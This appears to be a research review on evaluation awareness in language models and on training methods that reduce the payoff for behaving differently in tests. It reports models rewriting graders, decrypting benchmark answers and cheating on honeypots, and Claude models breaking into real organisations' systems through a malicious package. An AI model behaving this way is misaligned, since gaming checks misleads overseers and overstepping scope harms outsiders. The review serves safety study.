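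Other models mention tests far more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often referred to being tested. But these rates mainly indicate how readily a model writes about tests. A low rate could mean that the model did not detect the test or that it detected the test but did not mention it.

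To test whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change the cue or the model's reasoning about it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes two such experiments with OpenAI's models. Covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed the reasoning in which a model noted that it was being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Neither change had a complete effect, perhaps because recognition is only one influence on behaviour, or because removing the words left the recognition in place.

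*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested a simpler change on two of Anthropic's models. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

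The line tells the model that it is in a test, so the experiment measures how much the model uses the cue, not how well it finds one. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that two successive versions of a model can respond very differently to the same cue. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, yet it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much. Its good results on honeypots may therefore overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

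Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, offer mixed evidence on how much awareness of a test changes behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company tried to measure those effects more directly. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had done so in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

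cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the card hardly estimates how the model's choices changed, or by how much. A choice shaped by test awareness might be better, worse or merely more cautious. The 43% also depends on the judge's reading of the internal activity, whereas peralice and the researchers Hobbhahn cites changed something and compared the results.

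Recognising a test can also raise a model's score directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The model was not in training at the time, so the higher score could not reinforce this behaviour. A training task with the same weakness could give the behaviour full reward.

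Behaviour can differ greatly between contexts even when the payoff is small. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a limit on how much a model's average loss can differ between testing and deployment. If losses lie between 0 and *B*, and *I* is the information the model has about which context it is in, the difference is at most *B*√(2*I*). When the two contexts are equally common and the cue is right 80% of the time, this limit is 0.62*B*, and the largest difference actually possible is 0.60*B*.

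The formula fails when one context is rare, because rarity shrinks the average payoff without limiting how much behaviour can change. With a perfect cue to a 2% context, the formula would allow a difference of only 0.44*B*, although a model could behave perfectly in the common context and as badly as possible in the rare one.

### The cost of a wrong reading

A series of accidents in 2026 showed what can happen when a model treats a real setting as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer analysis. Each test gave the model a fictional company to attack and a secret to retrieve. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access,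 but a configuration error had given it access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them, at a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning generally described its surroundings as a simulation, and even described the security scanners that installed its package as scripted characters in the exercise.

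The model could recognise evidence that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each program output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. It attributed the output to the simulation after 72% of them, and did not address whether the output was real or simulated after the rest.

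A strong initial belief that the exercise was simulated could not by itself justify this. Suppose only one such exercise in a thousand touches real systems, and each output is an independent cue that is right 80% of the time. Five outputs pointing to a real system would raise the probability from 0.1% to about one half. The actual outputs were not independent, but there were more than 1,800 actions. And if harming a real company is a hundred times as bad as needlessly stopping an exercise, the model should stop once the probability passes 1%, which would take two such outputs.

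Misreading was only part of the problem. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

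The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. The other cases support this distinction. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided that it was inside a copy of the whole internet.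 It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points.

This kind of harm can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. In a later system card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

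The harm in these cases fell on outsiders, but the payoff formula includes only losses that a grader scores. If every hacking exercise in training is simulated, a model loses no reward by treating them all as simulations, however much harm that habit would do on a real network. This could explain why a model that can recognise a real system fails to act on the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis. Anthropic investigated its training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

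### Nobody has reported the payoff itself

Anthropic's search and the study of o3 by Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often a kind of reasoning occurred, but not how much reward the models gained from it. A habit can become more common without bringing more reward, as happened in the simulations of equally rewarded behaviours.

The payoff is the reward the model earned minus the most it could have earned by ignoring the context. None of these studies, system cards or incident reports gives this figure for a frontier training run. The recognition studies provide rough values for *s* and *f*, but the share of training episodes in each context and the rewards at stake in them would have to come from developers' records.

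## Which changes to training would shrink the payoff?

Developers can reduce the payoff without knowing its size. The payoff depends on how much reward a model loses by behaving the same way in two contexts and on how well a cue distinguishes them, so developers can change either the rewards or the cue. Making lenient graders rarer may not be enough, as the experiments with gameable users showed. Because training doesn't score behaviour in deployment, even a payoff of zero would not guarantee that a model behaves the same way there as in training.

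### Fixing the rewards

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tested ways to remove the reward for cheating. The models had to combine some numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that graded it, so it could earn full reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of puzzles. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty *p*, so that a real solution earned 1, cheating earned 1 − *p* and failure earned 0. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. We would expect this from average reward, because cheating earns more on average than an honest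 attempt when the chance of solving the puzzle honestly is below 1 − *p*. That threshold is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest.

A penalty requires a way to detect cheating. In this experiment, comparing the files before and after was enough, but detection is harder in most real tasks. A model that had only learned to avoid one detectable trick should still cheat in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems where the usual trick was to write the expected answers into the code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one. The improvement carried over to a different kind of cheating, but the rate was still well above the original model's 3%.

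Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning worked even better. The model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result of any method. But cheating would still have earned full reward, so this changed the model's starting tendency, not the payoff. Another model might still discover how to cheat on its own, as two of eight did in runs without example solutions.

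Developers can't fix every grader, because some work is too hard to check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests concentrating good grading near the end of training, in areas such as safety research. It argues that a model that already tries to score well would need little training to adjust, and might need only an honest description of the new grading. The model's work would improve, but it would depend on the grader just as much. If its behaviour changed whenever the description changed, that would reveal the dependence, as it did in the experiments on o3.

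### Making contexts harder to distinguish

More realistic training tasks make a cue less accurate, which can remove the whole payoff, as in the example with strict and lenient graders. But a few unmistakable episodes could preserve part of the payoff, so developers need to know which features make a task recognizable.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to check whether testing software reveals to a model that it is being tested. Researchers summarise tasks from real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute and run them again inside their testing software. If a model recognises the reruns as tests but not the original sessions, the software is probably the cause. The method needs records of real use, which organisations may be unwilling to share.

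A model that stops mentioning tests may still respond to them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are notes in code about the kind of data it handles, during tests but not in real use. The model sometimes added them without mentioning that it was being tested. Changing a cue and watching the behaviour, as in the honeypot experiment, is therefore a better way to check whether making tests more realistic has worked than looking for mentions of tests.

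Developers can also train a model so that its internal activity carries less information about the context. In February 2026, Santos-Grueiro tested a method called regime-blind fine-tuning. A small network, the probe, is trained to predict the context from the activity of the model's last layer. The training algorithm calculates which change to the model would make the probe more accurate, then makes the opposite change. Ordinary training on the task continues at the same time to keep the model useful. A strength setting controls how much weight the reversed changes get.

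Santos-Grueiro applied the method to three deliberately trained failures in two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families:

| Failure | Model | Effect of increasing the strength | Could the probe still identify the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a flat-earther | Qwen | Stopped only near the maximum | No, from about half the maximum |
| Agreeing with a flat-earther | Llama | Stopped, then returned | Yes, when the failure stopped |
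| Writing insecure code in a certain year | Qwen | Never stopped | Yes, throughout |
| Writing insecure code in a certain year | Llama | Stopped, then returned | Reported inconsistently |
| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Qwen | Stopped at high strength | No, from the same point |
| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Llama | Stopped, returned, stopped again | Yes, with varying accuracy |

Only Qwen's leak of the secret followed the intended pattern, stopping as the context became unreadable. Llama stopped agreeing with the flat-earther while the probe could still identify the context, so the training may have broken the link between the cue and the response without removing the cue. The paper counts Llama's insecure code as a similar case, but one graph's caption gives the probe's accuracy as near chance.

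The opposite problem is that a probe can fail while the dependence remains, as happened when Qwen agreed with the flat-earther. For much of the range, the probe did no better than chance, yet the model still gave the flat-earther the wrong answer and a scientist the right one, so it must have kept the information in a form the probe could not detect. Stronger probes at other layers would be a better check, along with tests of behaviour at several strengths, since some failures returned as the strength increased.

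The evidence is also coarse, because each failure rate depends on a fixed prompt and the answers were mostly either all correct or all incorrect. The models could usually still do the task, although the strongest settings made Llama's training unstable in the secret-leaking case. In real use, a model may need some of the information that this training removes.

### Labelling the context openly

*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach and makes the cue as clear as possible. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, hoping the model will learn to associate the behaviour with that instruction. Sensing the instruction may still earn reward, but developers leave it out when they deploy the model, so it should never appear in deployment.

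In the number-puzzle experiment, Khalifa and colleagues told two models during training that they could override the test. Both cheated on nearly every puzzle, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the instruction. However, the model the researchers followed in detail solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. Forbidding the model to touch the test prevented most cheating but also hurt performance. The share of real solutions settled near 40% with mild wording and fell to zero with strict wording.

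Zhao, Wu and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader the model could replace with its own. They then tested it with different system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message.

| Training method | Correct solutions, programmer prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, no system prompt | Cheating, prompt forbidding it |
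|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| Usual penalty for departing from the starting model | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same penalty, applied with no system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning without inoculation produced the highest rate of cheating under a prompt that forbade it. Inoculation reduced that rate only to 39.1% and lost most of the gain in correct solutions. Results also varied widely between runs. The two studies used different models, tasks and tricks, so it is unclear why inoculation contained the cheating in only one of them.

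One possible explanation, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, is that a model has a default persona, its usual way of behaving as an assistant, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that puts the model close to this persona would change the persona, so the new behaviour would spread to other prompts. Across 120 trained models, behaviour did tend to spread less beyond its training prompt when that prompt produced internal activity further from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

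They also tested this explanation by training a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, then teaching it to cheat under the mentor prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the mentor prompt than under others, but adding that step eliminated the difference. If the explanation is right, an inoculation label should work best when it is very different from the model's ordinary role, but the researchers did not test this for the label in their programming experiment.

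The most successful method in the table, *persona-preserving regularisation*, trains the model under one prompt and penalises changes in how it behaves with no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this stopped cheating even under the training prompt because the model tried to cheat less often, which gave reinforcement learning less to strengthen. When they taught models harmful behaviour from examples instead, the same kind of penalty produced a conditional policy, confining the behaviour to the training prompt. In one test, it cut misaligned answers from 49% to 5% when a trigger code was absent, but left them at 61% when the code was present. Developers therefore need to test under the training prompt, and under prompts that invite cheating, before concluding that the behaviour has gone.

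### When the label still works

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden dependence in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. After training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate was 25% when they asked for the answers in a format that resembled code.

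Further training on good examples worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate was 0.41% with the code-like format, still about ten times the rate without it.

Inoculation left larger gaps. GPT-4.1 models that had learned to misbehave under the label "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved when the prompt described them as direct and honest, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not. In another experiment, the label told the model to adopt an unexpected character, and a prompt telling it never to do so could also bring back the behaviour. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, similar and opposite prompts no longer had any effect, but the exact label still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

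An invented label doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a made-up token as the label, but related phrases such as "quarantine mode" still increased misbehaviour, and prompts that negated the label often did too.

Developers can't test every prompt, so they need a way to find likely triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on the labelled training examples. Their inoculated 7-billion-weight models misbehaved 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the label, although the label asked for malice. Across prompts, similarity of internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with misbehaviour, against 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts.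 The researchers picked the layer with the highest correlation, which may overstate the result, but the method could help developers choose which prompts to test first.

Once developers know a trigger, they can train against it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes taking an inoculated model's answers without the label and training it to answer similarly when the label is present. This is easiest when developers chose the cue themselves, because they would first have to find a cue that the model picked up during ordinary training. If paraphrases of the label still changed the model's behaviour afterwards, the training would have removed the effect of only one version of the cue.

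### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers can also try to influence which policy a model learns when several earn the same reward. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

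However, training on these test-like cases did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The training had made the original test less useful for detecting misalignment that remained in other situations.

Training generalized better when the examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the assistant giving carefully reasoned advice. Three million tokens of these examples improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the reasoning mattered greatly. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. The method needs little data, but it depends on developers having sound principles and a model that can apply them well.

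The audits are tests too, so good results in them can't rule out that the model recognises tests in general. Researchers could check by repeating the audits with cues that suggest real use. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, so developers would still have to fix those rewards.
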